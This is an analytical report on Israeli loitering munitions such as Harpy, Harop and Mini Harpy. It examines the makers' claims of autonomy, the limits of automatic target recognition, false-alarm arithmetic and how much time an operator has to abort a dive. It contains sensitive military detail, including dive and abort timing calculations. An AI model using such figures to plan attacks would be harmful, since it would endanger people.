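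Later publicity is less helpful because IAI and its partners use "autonomous" loosely. In June 2026 the American firm Palladyne AI acquired the right to make and sell all three weapons in the United States. Chomsky, in *Palladyne AI and IAI partner to manufacture and market combat-proven loitering munitions*, reports that Harpy and Harop are both "designed for autonomous operation against enemy air defenses". Yet IAI advertises a man-in-the-loop attack in its own Harop brochure. Since the word is applied even to Harop, "fully autonomous" on a list of Mini Harpy's features is weak evidence that it attacks silent vehicles without human approval.

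The narrow reading is the best supported. The Aviationist had IAI's help, and its account is the only one that matches each seeker to a type of control. The narrow reading also requires only capabilities that IAI had already sold in Harpy and Harop. But the article is almost five years old, and IAI could have since extended the autonomous mode to the camera through new software, with no visible change to the aircraft. The claim that Mini Harpy can attack silent targets by itself is unproven, though IAI's current wording does not rule it out.

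### Specifications and buyers

IAI's figures for Mini Harpy have changed since the launch, and the endurance figures still disagree.

| | 2019 announcement | Product page | September 2025 brochure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Endurance | 2 hours | At least 80 minutes | 1 hour |
| Weight | 45 kg | 50 kg | 50 kg |
| Warhead | About 8 kg | 7 kg | 7 kg |
| Range | 100 km | 100 km | 100 km |

The finished weapon may have turned out heavier than IAI planned, but that would not explain why 80 minutes and one hour are both in current use. Palladyne's 2026 product page repeats IAI's figure of at least 80 minutes, along with IAI's offer of fully autonomous operation. The two figures may be for different speeds or weather.

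The difference affects how long Mini Harpy can wait. Kayser gives its loitering speed as 55 to 85 knots. At 85 knots it would take about 38 minutes to fly 100 kilometres, leaving roughly 20 minutes for searching if the battery lasts an hour and more than 80 if it lasts two. Harpy can stay up for nine hours, so the situation on the ground has much less time to change before an attack when a crew launches Mini Harpy in its autonomous mode than when it launches Harpy.

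Wylie's 2023 article and IAI's brochure describe the same Mini Harpy sensors but count them differently. The article describes a "triple seeker", counting the day camera, the night camera and the radio receiver separately. The brochure counts the two cameras as one EO/IR seeker and calls its combination with the radio receiver "dual".

Nobody has publicly confirmed a buyer of Mini Harpy by name. When it made its debut at Aero India, IAI told the trade publication Shephard that it had more than one launch customer, but Shephard's *Aero India 2019* (2019) does not identify them. The best candidate is Estonia, which ordered loitering munitions from IAI in May 2023 for more than €100 million. Janes reports that a mock-up of Mini Harpy was at the signing, but that a spokesperson for the Estonian procurement agency would say only that the purchase came from IAI's "family of loitering munitions".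 Flight International concluded from IAI's photographs that the sale included Mini Harpy. Egozi later wrote, without citing a document, that the contract was for munitions "such as the Harop and Mini-Harpy".

Two more countries, both unnamed, ordered $145 million worth of IAI's long-range munitions, a group that includes Mini Harpy, in November 2023. Wylie did not report which models they chose. In December 2024 Estonia opened a further tender worth €400 million, and several Israeli companies sought permission to bid. IAI showed Mini Harpy again at the Association of the United States Army's annual exhibition in Washington in October 2025. Army Recognition noted then that neither Israel nor IAI had published a list of operators.

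The June 2026 agreement with Palladyne gives the company exclusive American production and marketing rights, but it is not an order. Palladyne is to adapt the weapons to American requirements, and Chomsky quotes an IAI executive who cited Palladyne's "advanced autonomy" as one reason for choosing it. An American Mini Harpy might therefore automate different decisions from the one IAI sells now. The publicity for the deal also names a newer kind of target for Mini Harpy, the sensor arrays that troops use to detect drones. Arrays that rely on radar emit signals, so even on the narrow reading Mini Harpy could attack them without a person's approval.

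## What can automatic target recognition do in these weapons?

Harpy recognises radars by their signals and attacks when it finds a match. Automatic target recognition (ATR) is harder when the target is a vehicle that emits no signal and must be recognised in a camera image, and IAI's claims about this are vague. Two other Israeli makers, UVision and Aeronautics, advertise ATR by name, but mostly in terms that suggest it helps find or follow targets, not decide whether to attack them.

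### Four functions

Publicity for loitering munitions often runs four functions together. Suppose a munition's camera passes over a lorry on a road.

1. Detection: the software notices that something is there, such as a warm patch or a group of pixels moving against the background.
2. Classification: it assigns the object to a class. "Vehicle" is a fairly easy class, "lorry" is harder and "missile launcher" is harder still.
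3. Tracking: it follows an object that a person has chosen from one video frame to the next. It doesn't need to know what the object is, and would follow a cow just as willingly as a tank.
4. Decision to attack: it starts the dive without waiting for anyone.

Only detection and classification are ATR. Tracking is part of terminal guidance.

Once the classifier works, automating the attack takes very little extra software. If it classifies an object as a launcher with 90 per cent confidence, one rule could draw a box on the operator's screen and another could start the dive. So a weapon that has ATR does not necessarily attack by itself. Kayser describes two drones that recognise targets but reportedly wait for a person. The Chinese maker of the Blowfish, a small armed helicopter, says the aircraft can identify vehicles, drones and people, but it attacks only after an operator approves. The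 Australian Drone 40 can distinguish the radar profile of certain targets, such as a T-72 tank, and its maker's chief executive has said it will never attack one without human confirmation.

A weapon described as "automatic" does not necessarily have ATR. A Korean newspaper reported in 2012 that the Devil Killer, a South Korean loitering munition, could "automatically find what it will strike". According to the manufacturer's account, which Watts and Bode also quote, the operator identifies targets on the camera image and then starts "either a manual or automatic strike". In that account, the automatic part begins after the operator has recognised the target.

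### Why a radar is easier to recognise than a lorry

According to Boulanin and Verbruggen, automation is feasible when developers can express the task as a mathematical problem and model the surroundings in advance. Recognising a radar meets both conditions fairly well. Its signal has a few measurable properties, such as frequency, pulse length and the interval between pulses, which software can compare with a stored library. Neither camouflage netting nor the direction in which the vehicle is parked changes these properties much. The radar must also transmit to be useful, so its crew cannot hide the signal while using it.

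Matching a radar's signal to a library can fail if the crew changes the radar's settings, a decoy imitates it, or the library is out of date. The signal also doesn't show who is standing beside the antenna. But few civilian objects transmit anything like a missile battery's radar, so the software has few similar civilian signals to reject.

A vehicle has no such fixed signature in a picture. Its outline changes with the angle of view, and a munition may approach from any side. A net or a tree can hide half of it. In infrared, a lorry with a hot engine looks different from the same lorry after a night in a field, and rain or low cloud may hide both. An army can also put out an inflatable launcher as a decoy. Civilian traffic may be the hardest problem, because a launcher built on a lorry chassis, with its load covered, can look very like a crane or a fuel tanker.

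These problems get worse with distance. An infrared camera 640 pixels wide with a ten-degree field of view would be a plausible design, though it is not a published specification of any of these weapons. With that camera, a lorry three metres wide would span fewer than four pixels at three kilometres and eleven at one kilometre. Eleven pixels are much more useful, but Mini Harpy at its advertised top speed flies a kilometre in about ten seconds. A munition can zoom in or circle for a closer look, but it then searches less ground.

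Automatic target recognition has existed since the 1970s. In 2017 Boulanin and Verbruggen wrote that its performance "rapidly deteriorates" as surroundings become more cluttered and the weather gets worse, and they described machine learning in weapons as still experimental. Image recognition has improved a great deal since then. Kayser wrote in 2021 that faster processors, neural networks and better sensors had made a wider variety of target profiles possible. He also noted that most earlier weapons with automated targeting worked at sea or in the air, where backgrounds are less cluttered. On land there are far more civilians and objects of every kind.

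Older target recognition software compared each picture with a template, whereas a neural network learns from example pictures. This helps it recognize vehicles that are partly hidden or seen from odd angles, but its performance depends on the examples. A network trained on clean launchers in a desert may do badly with muddy ones in a wood, and an enemy can deliberately create conditions that the developers didn't have pictures of. A test result from one place is therefore weak evidence of how the same software will perform in another.

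### What IAI claims

IAI's Harop product page lists "Detection, recognition, acquisition and attack of a wide range of high value target types". This could describe ATR followed by an attack, but it could also describe a weapon with a good camera and an operator who does all the recognising. "Detection" and "recognition" are standard terms for camera performance, which engineers rate by the distance at which a person looking at the picture could detect an object or recognise its type. IAI's October 2025 brochure, which says Harop will "locate and identify" targets, has the same ambiguity.

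In its September 2025 brochure for Mini Harpy, IAI promises "automatic search and engagement" without mentioning ATR or artificial intelligence. IAI has used similar language for Rotem L, a six-kilogram quadcopter that a soldier can control from a tablet. Watts and Bode found that IAI advertised an autonomous "attack" mode for it, but other reports describe a human in the loop and say that Rotem flies back if it receives no authorisation to attack. "Autonomous attack" therefore seems to mean that the machine carries out an attack a person has approved. If IAI uses "automatic engagement" in the same way, it is claiming that Mini Harpy can track targets automatically, and perhaps detect them, while the operator decides whether to attack. This is only an inference from one product to another.

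Outside reports make stronger claims, with little to support them. Autonomy Global's *AI-Powered Loitering Munition Systems Set New Standard for Battlefield Autonomy* says that IAI is equipping Mini Harpy and Rotem with "AI-driven autonomous detection". Even if this is correct, the detection software could just as easily help an operator as replace one. In its report on the 2026 agreement to make IAI's munitions in the United States, The Jerusalem Post says that both Harpy and Harop autonomously find and attack targets including missile launchers and command posts. This cannot be right for Harpy, which can't find a launcher that isn't transmitting. The newspaper has apparently merged the two weapons' target lists, so its report is poor evidence that Harop recognises launchers by itself.

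For camera-guided attacks, IAI's wording could describe either software that suggests targets to an operator or software that only follows a target the operator has picked. The only good evidence that recognition by an IAI munition starts an attack is for radar homing.

### Cutlass

By the late 1990s, IAI was working on the problem of silent targets. It planned a Harpy derivative with Raytheon called Cutlass, short for Combat Uninhabited Target Locate and Strike System. The partners designed it for six-hour missions at about 100 knots and showed it at the Paris Air Show in 1999.

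Cutlass is sometimes credited with ATR. Defense Update's *Hunter Killer Drone Target Ballistic Missile Launchers* doesn't mention ATR. It describes a system that would locate a potential target and send the information to an operator on the ground, who would confirm the identification and give permission to attack. Defense Update calls this "semi-autonomous" and contrasts it with Harpy. This arrangement is level 3 on Sharkey's scale, with a human in the loop.

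Cutlass needed at least automatic detection, because something other than the operator had to notice the potential target first. It is less clear whether it needed to recognise images. Its main task was still to attack air defences, which a radio receiver could find, and Defense Update mentions hunting ballistic missile launchers and vehicles as possibilities "with different seekers". Cutlass was also a proposal, so descriptions of it do not establish that the recognition software worked. The Center for the Study of the Drone lists a Cutlass from another American firm, L3 Technologies, which appears to be a different weapon.

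Under the plan for Cutlass, the machine would find a candidate target and a person would decide whether to attack it. Twenty years later, Kayser describes a similar division of work for Mini Harpy's cued attack.

### UVision, Elbit and Aeronautics

The three other Israeli makers use more explicit language than IAI, though it is not always clearer.

UVision makes the Hero-120, a camera-guided munition for attacking tanks and other vehicles. In October 2024 its American subsidiary announced a launcher that can fire several at once. The company promised "real-time AI-driven automatic target recognition" in the announcement, which ASDNews carried as *UVisionUSA Unveils Autonomous Multi-Launch Loitering Munition System* (2024). The announcement also quotes the chairman, Ran Gozali, on the ability to "autonomously decide the engagement of multiple targets".

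The sentence is badly built and can be read in several ways. Taken literally, it describes a machine that decides to attack. But its grammatical subject is "operators", which would make them the ones deciding. It could also mean that the software assigns munitions to targets from a list that people or other sensors have supplied. The announcement gives operators "full mission control" and the ability to abort, but doesn't say that they must approve each target. The software might therefore only suggest an attack to an operator, or the attack might go ahead unless somebody stops it.

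A year later, Gozali gave a narrower account of ATR in the munitions themselves. Valpolini (2025), in *DSEI 2025*, quotes him as saying that UVision had added ATR and visual motion detection "to improve accuracy in the homing phase". Homing begins after the target has been chosen, so here ATR helps the munition stay on that target during the dive. It could, for example, find a tank again after smoke has hidden it. Valpolini understood that testing was complete and that the early 2026 production batch would include the new features.

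The same interview suggests that a machine outside the munition could choose the target. In a project in India, which was still in development, a surveillance system is to collect fixed and moving targets and pass them to the munitions. Either that system or battle management software would assign the targets. The software inside a Hero might then only track a target that a computer elsewhere had picked, and inspecting the munition would reveal little about who chose the target.

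Elbit Systems' SkyStriker has been given different labels for the same described function, striking targets that an operator designates. When the company presented it at the 2017 Paris Air Show, IsraelDefense's *Elbit Systems Unveils SkyStriker* (2017) called it "remotely operated" and said it struck "operator-marked targets". Elbit Systems' February 2025 brochure, *SkyStriker* (2025), calls it "fully autonomous" and says it can "locate, acquire and strike operator-designated targets". An Elbit official quoted by Watts and Bode described target selection in 2017 as "really just dragging and dropping an icon on the screen", and the company's promotional film shows an "automatic video tracker" following a moving vehicle. The munition tracks a target that a person has chosen, then dives on it.

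Janes' *Indian Army orders locally produced loitering munitions* says that SkyStriker can also seek and acquire "targets of opportunity", meaning targets that nobody planned to attack before the mission. The phrase doesn't imply that the software chooses the target, because an operator could spot it on the video and mark it in flight.

The Orbiter 1K, made by Aeronautics, is a small munition based on the company's Orbiter 2 surveillance drone. Flight International reported that it has a "shoot and forget" mode, and that its operator can bring it back if the "planned target" is not detected. Someone therefore chooses the target beforehand, but the munition may start the attack when it detects an object in the expected place. Without classification, it could not distinguish a lorry chosen as the target from another parked in the same place. The report does not explain how detection works or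 whether the operator must confirm it. Other press reports that Watts and Bode cite describe an operator who watches the video throughout.

Aeronautics itself claims less in its January 2023 brochure, *Loitering Munition UAS*, which describes a munition with the Orbiter 1K's weight and wingspan. The brochure advertises "advanced guidance capabilities" and "advanced autonomous flight modes" but does not mention automatic target recognition. It lists the target types as "soft-shell vehicles; human", which describes what the warhead can damage. If this were a target profile, "human" would cover everyone in the loiter area.

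ATR first appeared by name with a newer model, the Orbiter 2 LM, which Aeronautics announced on 6 June 2024, according to Seapower's *Aeronautics Introduces New Operating Concept for Latest Loitering Munition System* (2024). IsraelDefense's *Aeronautics Unveils Its Latest Loitering Munition System, the Orbiter 2 LM* reports "onboard Automatic Target Recognition (ATR)" and video motion detection on both the munition and its surveillance counterpart, the Orbiter 2 ISR. A surveillance drone doesn't need software that starts a dive, so if the two aircraft run the same ATR, it probably points out objects to an operator. Aeronautics could still have added an attack rule to the armed version.

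### How many detections would be wrong?

UVision's announcement, the Aeronautics brochure and IAI's Mini Harpy brochure give no detection or false alarm rates. Tests of similar software on other cameras would not supply them, because the rates depend on the sensor, the training images and the location. The arithmetic below uses invented numbers, not measurements of these products, to show what such rates would mean.

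Suppose a munition searches an area with 200 vehicles and similar objects, of which 5 are valid targets. Its software detects 90 per cent of valid targets and wrongly reports 2 per cent of everything else. On average, it will detect 4.5 of the valid targets and wrongly report 3.9 of the other 195 objects, so 46 per cent of its 8.4 detections will be wrong. A munition that dived on the first object it detected would have almost an even chance of hitting the wrong thing, even though its detection and false alarm rates seem good.

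The general formula for the share of detections that are wrong is

f(N − n) / [dn + f(N − n)]

where N is the number of objects, n the number of valid targets, d the detection rate and f the false alarm rate. The result depends heavily on how rare the targets are.

| Situation | Detection rate | False alarm rate | Correct detections | False detections | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 targets among 200 objects | 90% | 2% | 4.5 | 3.9 | 46% |
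| 1 target among 200 objects | 90% | 2% | 0.9 | 4.0 | 82% |
| 5 targets among 200 objects, in bad weather | 70% | 5% | 3.5 | 9.8 | 74% |
| 5 enemy radars among 10 emitters | 90% | 2% | 4.5 | 0.1 | 2% |

The last row shows a second reason why radars are easier to recognise. Even with software no better than the camera's, an anti-radiation seeker makes far fewer mistakes if there are only five other emitters that it could mistake for its target. It would lose much of this advantage in a busy port, where many ships have radars.

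Developers can reduce false alarms by raising the confidence the software needs to report a target, but the software will then miss more real targets. In the first case, the false alarm rate would have to fall from 2 per cent to about 0.26 per cent for the software to still find 4.5 targets with only 10 per cent of its detections wrong.

### What human approval would catch

Suppose the munition must now show each detection to a human in the loop, who approves every valid target and rejects four out of five false ones. The operator then wrongly approves 0.78 of the 3.9 false detections, so about one in seven approvals is wrong, compared with 46 per cent of attacks without the operator. If there is still a human in the loop but they reject only one false detection in five, 3.1 remain, and 41 per cent of approvals are wrong.

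The operator can improve on the software's judgement when they have additional information, such as a closer view, a report that a convoy of fuel tankers is passing, or knowledge that the building next door is a school. This is much harder if the operator has only the picture that misled the software. An inflatable launcher good enough to fool a classifier may well fool a tired person looking at the same forty pixels. Requiring the operator's approval also doesn't help find the half a target that the software misses on average, unless the operator keeps searching the rest of the video independently.

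People tend to do less of that searching when a machine helps them. In *Does automation bias decision-making?*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) had volunteers do a simulated flying task, some of them with a computer that monitored the instruments and recommended actions. The computer was very reliable but not perfect, and the volunteers who had it did worse at monitoring than those who didn't. They missed events it failed to point out, and they followed its wrong recommendations even when other, completely reliable instruments contradicted them. Operators in a missile shelter work in a different setting, but they have a similar task of checking a machine that is usually correct.

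In March 2003 an American Patriot air defence battery shot down a British Tornado jet returning from Iraq, killing both of its crew. Patriot's software had classified the jet as an incoming anti-radiation missile, and the battery's crew fired because they believed they were under attack. The British inquiry found several causes, among them that the criteria for that class of missile were too broad and that the army had trained Patriot crews to react quickly and trust the system. The battery's crew had very little time to decide and relied mainly on the incorrect information on their display.

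Time pressure would be a problem for operators of loitering munitions too, especially if one person handles several. Gozali told Valpolini that customers want one operator to control two to four. Four munitions, each searching an area like the one in the first example, would together produce about 34 detections. Over a twenty-minute search, that is one every 36 seconds, without allowing for time spent guiding an attack or watching a dive. An operator could reject an obvious bus at that pace, but telling a launcher from a covered crane would take longer. While the operator zoomed in on one munition's picture, the other three would keep producing detections to review.

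## How much control does an abort function give?

An abort function lets an operator call off an attack if something changes after it has begun, but only while the munition is still high enough to pull out of its dive. IAI promises that Mini Harpy's operators keep control "up to the last moment", but doesn't say when that moment comes. At the speed IAI advertises, a vertical dive from 1,500 metres lasts about 15 seconds. On moderate assumptions, an operator can respond only to what happens in the first seven seconds.

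### Operator abort and automatic abort

In an operator abort, a person calls off the attack for any reason they judge sufficient, including one nobody foresaw. For example, a family may have walked out of a house, or a supposed launcher may turn out to be a crane. In an automatic abort, the munition breaks off the attack when its sensor readings meet a condition that programmers set in advance, as Harpy does when its target radar stops transmitting.

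Harpy aborts its attack if the target radar stops transmitting, whether or not civilians are nearby. If a bus stops beside a transmitting radar, the attack continues because the signal has not changed. An automatic abort is faster than one ordered by an operator, since it needs no radio link and does not depend on a person noticing a problem. IAI could in principle add a rule to protect bystanders, but the munition would then need software that recognises people during a dive, which is much harder than detecting the loss of a signal.

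The Aviationist blurs this difference by saying that a Harop attack, like a Harpy attack, can be aborted if the target no longer meets the conditions for it. Harpy's conditions are in its software, while Harop's operator decides which conditions matter.

### Approving an attack and stopping one

A person may be able to approve an attack but not stop it. A soldier who fires a fire-and-forget missile at a tank has approved the attack and cannot take it back. When Mini Harpy homes on a radar by itself, its operator can stop the attack, but nobody has approved it. Harop's operator can both approve and stop an attack, while Harpy's crew can do neither after launch.

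Operators also usually have more time to approve an attack than to abort one. An operator who is unsure what the video shows can usually keep the munition circling for another ten minutes before approving an attack. Once the dive starts, the munition's height and speed limit the time left to abort.

An operator who has approved an attack is also better prepared to stop it, because they are already looking at the target when the dive begins and only have to notice a change. If the munition starts the attack by itself, the operator must first realise this, then work out what it is attacking. An abort function is therefore a poor replacement for approval, though it is useful when the operator has both.

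### What IAI promises

IAI advertises an operator abort for all three of its camera-carrying munitions described here. In its 2017 announcement of the naval Harop, IAI linked the ability to abort in real time to avoiding collateral damage. When it unveiled Green Dragon at the Singapore Airshow, it offered an "abort and go around" capability to prevent both collateral damage and "mistaken targeting". An abort to avoid collateral damage responds to a change on the ground, such as a person arriving, while an abort to prevent mistaken targeting corrects a mistake the operator made when approving the attack.

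IAI makes its broadest claim for Mini Harpy. According to the 2019 statement that Lappin quotes, IAI designed it for "control up to the last moment, including cessation of attack at any stage". The Aviationist adds that after an abort the munition performs a recovery manoeuvre and returns to its loiter orbit. IAI's 2025 brochure describes the capability more briefly, as "Abort and re-attack capabilities".

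In the sentence before its promise of control, IAI said that Mini Harpy locks on to a threat and attacks it for "a quick, lethal closure". A faster attack leaves less time to stop it.

To abort and attack again, the operator needs a working link, and Harop could lose its direct link low in a dive at long range. The operator also needs video clear enough to show the problem, and there may be none if Mini Harpy is following a radar signal down through cloud. The operator then has to notice the problem and send the command while the munition still has room to turn.

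### The last useful moment

At its brochure speed of 200 knots, or about 103 metres a second, Mini Harpy takes 14.6 seconds to dive vertically from 1,500 metres. The starting height and all the delays below are assumptions, because IAI does not publish them.

To pull out of a vertical dive into level flight, an aircraft flies a quarter of a circle and loses height equal to the circle's radius, v²/a, where v is the speed and a is the turning acceleration. If Mini Harpy can turn at 3 g, or three times the acceleration of gravity, it needs 360 metres to pull out. It would cover that height in 3.5 seconds if it kept diving, so the turn must begin at least 3.5 seconds before the expected impact.

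The latest time at which something can happen on the ground and still lead to a successful abort, counted from the start of the dive, is

t = H/v − d − v/a

where H is the starting height and d is the total delay for video, recognition and command.

| | Quick | Moderate | Slow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video reaches the operator | 0.2 s | 0.5 s | 1.5 s |
| Operator recognises the problem and decides | 1.5 s | 3.0 s | 5.0 s |
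| Command reaches the munition and takes effect | 0.3 s | 0.5 s | 1.0 s |
| Pull-out | 2.1 s (5 g) | 3.5 s (3 g) | 5.2 s (2 g) |
| Total needed before impact | 4.1 s | 7.5 s | 12.7 s |
| Last useful moment after the dive begins | 10.5 s | 7.1 s | 1.9 s |
| Height at that moment | 420 m | 770 m | 1,310 m |

In the moderate case, the operator can do nothing about a person who steps into view during the second half of the dive. The operator must send the abort command at least four seconds before impact, when the munition is about 410 metres up. If Mini Harpy started the attack by itself and the operator needs another five seconds to notice and find the target on the screen, the last useful moment comes two seconds after the dive begins.

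These figures are generous in some ways. They leave no clearance for trees or buildings at the bottom of the turn. IAI also does not say whether 200 knots is a level speed or a diving speed, and an aircraft would normally go faster in a steep dive. At 150 metres a second, with the other moderate assumptions unchanged, the dive would last ten seconds and the operator would need nine of them. The link could also fail before the pull-out has to begin. At Mini Harpy's full range of 100 kilometres, the earth's curve would block a direct signal from an antenna near the ground once the munition was below about 590 metres, so the last moment for a useful abort command would come roughly two seconds earlier.

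Starting the dive from a low height leaves even less time to abort. If cloud forces the crew to keep the munition at 500 metres, a vertical dive lasts less than five seconds. On the moderate assumptions, the operator could not respond to anything that happened after the dive began.

A shallow dive gives the operator much more time to abort. From 1,500 metres at an angle of 30 degrees, the munition flies three kilometres in 29 seconds and needs only about 50 metres of height to level out. The operator could then respond to anything that happens in the first 24 seconds. But a steep dive has military advantages. The Aviationist notes that most air defence systems have a blind spot directly overhead, and a shallow approach gives the defenders longer to shoot, so making the dive safer for bystanders may put the munition at greater risk.

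A munition can also dive more slowly. The Polish Warmate has a "search mode" in which it dives slowly while the operator selects a target, according to the maker's brochure quoted by Bode and Watts.

The operator's field of view matters as much as the time available. From 770 metres up, a camera with a ten-degree field of view would show about 67 metres of ground on each side of the target. A bus travelling at 50 kilometres an hour covers 104 metres in 7.5 seconds, so a bus that will be beside the target at impact would still be out of view at the last moment when the operator could act on seeing it. A second munition or a drone filming a wider area could solve this, if somebody is watching its video too.

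The picture also gets clearer as the munition approaches, so the view that would best reveal a mistake comes too late for the operator to abort. If the image is 640 pixels wide, a three-metre lorry spans 14 pixels at 770 metres and 27 at 410 metres, by which point the operator must already have sent the abort command.

IAI promises that an operator can stop the attack "at any stage". This cannot be literally true if stopping means pulling out and going round again, because at some point the munition is too low to recover. The promise is closer to the truth if the operator is willing to lose the munition. At 3 g, Mini Harpy could move 50 metres sideways in a little under two seconds, so it could still miss the target even when it was too low to pull out. This would help only if there were somewhere empty to crash, and it would not allow the re-attack that IAI advertises.

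### After an abort

An operator who can abort and attack again a few minutes later has less reason to continue a doubtful attack than one who would waste the whole weapon by turning away.

Aborting an attack still uses up flight time. If Mini Harpy pulls out near the ground and climbs at five metres a second, another assumed figure, it needs five minutes to get back to 1,500 metres. That is a twelfth of the one-hour endurance given in its brochure. In the meantime the target may drive away, and its crew may have seen the munition pass overhead.

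Harop can fly for nine hours, which gives it far more time to try again, but it cannot be recovered after the flight. The Aviationist reports that IAI left landing gear and parachutes off Harpy and Harop to save cost and weight, and used a simple landing gear only on test prototypes. A Harop is therefore lost even if it finds no suitable target, which may tempt an operator to accept a doubtful one near the end of the flight. The Rotem quadcopter avoids this problem because it can fly back to its operator.

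### Aborts in tests and combat

There appears to be no public account of an operator stopping a dive by Harop, Green Dragon or Mini Harpy in a particular test or combat mission. The Jerusalem Post's *IAI exhibits upgraded HAROP suicide drone for clients* describes demonstrations in which Harop loitered for several hours until someone selected a target, then dived directly on to it. The article lists abort among the weapon's capabilities but does not report one during the demonstrations. Israel Defense's *IAI Introduces New Naval Application for its Green Dragon Loitering Munition* reports that the land version had completed trials of a full operational scenario "end to end". That description does not establish whether the trials included an abort.

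A lack of confirmed aborts in combat is weak evidence against the function, because an abort leaves no crater or wreckage for outsiders to find. A missed approach followed by a climb is also an ordinary manoeuvre for an aircraft, and IAI has advertised it for years to customers who can ask to see it. A bigger problem is that IAI's brochures for Harop and Mini Harpy give no minimum abort height, maximum dive angle for an abort or figure for the link delay. Without these, a buyer's lawyer or a journalist cannot tell whether "the last moment" is two seconds before impact or ten.

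### Does an abort function reduce civilian harm?

The manufacturers have a good case when their munitions are compared with mortars. A mortar crew cannot recall a bomb in the air, even if a child runs into the street. Green Dragon's operator can watch a house for up to two hours, attack when the street is empty and turn the munition away if somebody appears early in the dive. The Aviationist says Harop's ability to abort is especially useful in urban warfare and counter-terror operations. Bode and Watts acknowledge the argument, quoting a claim by the Center for the Study of the Drone that loitering may help users distinguish fighters from civilians better than they could with mortars, rockets and small missiles.

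Most of this advantage comes from waiting before the attack. An operator can learn who lives in a house by watching it for an hour, but a seven-second abort window leaves time only to react to something obvious.

Bode and Watts reply that loitering munitions also make it less certain where an attack will happen. This objection is strong for Mini Harpy when it selects radars by itself. It is weaker for Harop if the operator picks the target on video, because a person has then examined the specific object before the attack begins.

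They also warn more generally that an operator may have little or no time to review a target, and may not understand the situation or the system well enough to judge it. Advertisements tend to show operators in calm, orderly surroundings, but soldiers using small munitions such as Green Dragon may be close to the fighting and under fire, and may need more than three seconds to recognise a problem and decide whether to abort. The makers of Warmate claim that one person can control ten munitions at once for coordinated attacks, but nobody can watch ten dives closely enough to judge when to abort.

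Bode (2025) similarly argues in *Emerging Norms around Military Applications of AI* that automation has left air defence operators with little to do for long periods, until they must suddenly act, often with only a couple of seconds to decide. The comparison is weak for approving a Harop attack, because Harop's operator can normally choose when to attack, whereas air defence operators must respond to incoming missiles. It is much better for aborts, because once the munition is diving, Harop's operator also has only seconds to decide, perhaps after hours of uneventful watching.

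An abort function could also change which attacks commanders order. Bode and Watts catalogued 24 loitering munitions, of which makers advertise 18, including Harop, for use in populated areas. Civilians are probably safer if a commander uses Harop on a target in a town instead of shelling it. But if the commander would otherwise have left the target alone, the ability to abort has helped justify an attack that puts civilians at risk.

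## Can outsiders check the makers' claims?

Outsiders can compare what IAI has published at different times and learn a good deal about the hardware from photographs and wreckage. They can rarely find out whether a person or software chose the target in a particular attack, because the army that fired the munition holds the records and seldom publishes them. Even the best independent survey of these weapons depends heavily on the manufacturers' material.

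### A catalogue of 24 munitions

Watts and Bode published that survey, a catalogue of 24 loitering munitions from ten countries, in April 2023 and their analysis of it a month later. Eight of the weapons are Israeli. Harpy and Harop have their own entries, while Mini Harpy appears as a variant of Harpy. Each entry gives the weapon's range, sensors, buyers and history, and separately describes how it attacks by itself, what its operator controls, and how much of the flying is automatic.

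Bode and Watts's catalogue draws on manufacturers' marketing, defence ministries' publications, press reports, earlier catalogues and open-source intelligence from social media. They say they prioritised material from makers and ministries where possible, because press reports may contain mistakes or deliberate deception. This protects the catalogue from errors in second-hand accounts, but makers' exaggerations can still get into it.

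All 24 weapons appear to have some automated navigation. Makers advertise most of them as having a human in the loop, and a majority as letting the operator abort an attack. At least eight seem to have software that recognises targets or objects. None of those eight is Israeli, though the Israeli makers UVision and Aeronautics later began advertising automatic target recognition. Bode and Watts conclude that manufacturers widely accept human approval of each target as a principle, but that the weapons also appear to have a "latent capability" to select and strike targets without it. Anyone can check the first conclusion against the companies' advertising, but marketing material is much weaker evidence of what the software could do if somebody switched that capability on.

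Watts and Bode attach three warnings to the catalogue, one of which is that data are missing. For example, little was public about the American Phoenix Ghost before Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, and Taiwan rarely publishes specifications of its drones. Watts and Bode did not watch tests or use the weapons, and they ask readers to treat the entries as indicative.

Bode and Watts also warn that people use "autonomy" to mean different things. They quote Michael Horowitz, an American scholar, who observes that companies talk up autonomous features that often just correct the weapon's flight on the way to a target an operator has identified.

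Their last warning is about rules of engagement, the orders that set when soldiers may use force. Armies rarely publish these. A crew might have a munition with an autonomous mode and orders never to use it, and outsiders could not learn this from even a perfect technical description of the weapon.

The catalogue relies mostly on IAI for the part of its Harpy entry that covers autonomy and human control, including Mini Harpy's. Ten of the 13 footnotes in that part cite IAI's website or promotional videos, and two more cite only The Aviationist, whose article IAI helped to prepare. The remaining footnote cites Aviation Week and Kayser's report for the claim that Mini Harpy's radio receiver can cue its camera.

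The Harop entry draws on more outside analysts, but this doesn't make it more reliable. Three of the nine footnotes in the corresponding part cite analysts, including Antebi, for the poorly supported claim that Harop attacks autonomously or homes in on radar by itself. Analysts may have no reason to flatter the weapon, but they may also know less about it than the company that builds it.

Bode and Watts published their analysis in collaboration with Article 36 and recommend a binding treaty on autonomy in weapons. This position doesn't seem to have led them to overstate their evidence, since they say repeatedly that they cannot tell how armies use these weapons in practice.

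### What IAI has changed

The catalogue cites its sources by web address, and the links worked on 5 January 2023. IAI has since rewritten some of those pages, so a reader who follows a link today may not find the statement that Watts and Bode quoted. Their quotations are now a useful record of what IAI used to say.

| Weapon | Earlier wording | Later wording |
|---|---|---|
| Harpy | Product page, by January 2023: fully autonomous, with "Abort attack in case of target shut down" | October 2025 brochure and current product page: fully autonomous, with no mention of an abort |
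| Harop | Product page, by January 2023: the operator selects the target on video and can abort | October 2025 brochure: Harop locates and identifies targets, with a man-in-the-loop attack and an abort |
| Mini Harpy | February 2019 statement: operators keep control "up to the last moment" | Current product page: man in the loop or fully autonomous operation, with an abort |

The omission of the abort matters most for Harpy, because the abort was the only way the original weapon was said to stop an attack. Watts and Bode took their description of it from IAI's product page. At the same address, IAI still calls Harpy "Fully Autonomous" but no longer says what happens when a radar shuts down. IAI's October 2025 brochure also leaves this out. The evidence for the automatic abort is therefore IAI's older text and The Aviationist's January 2022 article.

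IAI may have shortened the text, since the brochure has only six highlights. It may also have decided the feature was bad advertising. A lawyer would read "Abort attack in case of target shut down" as a safeguard, but a radar crew could learn from it that they can survive by switching off their radar, and a buyer might well see that as a weakness.

Harpy itself may also have changed. Some newer anti-radiation missiles store a radar's position and keep flying towards it after the signal stops. If IAI had given Harpy this ability, the old sentence would be false. But IAI would have good reason to advertise such a valuable improvement, so the omission is only weak evidence that the weapon has changed, though a buyer would be unwise to assume that it hasn't.

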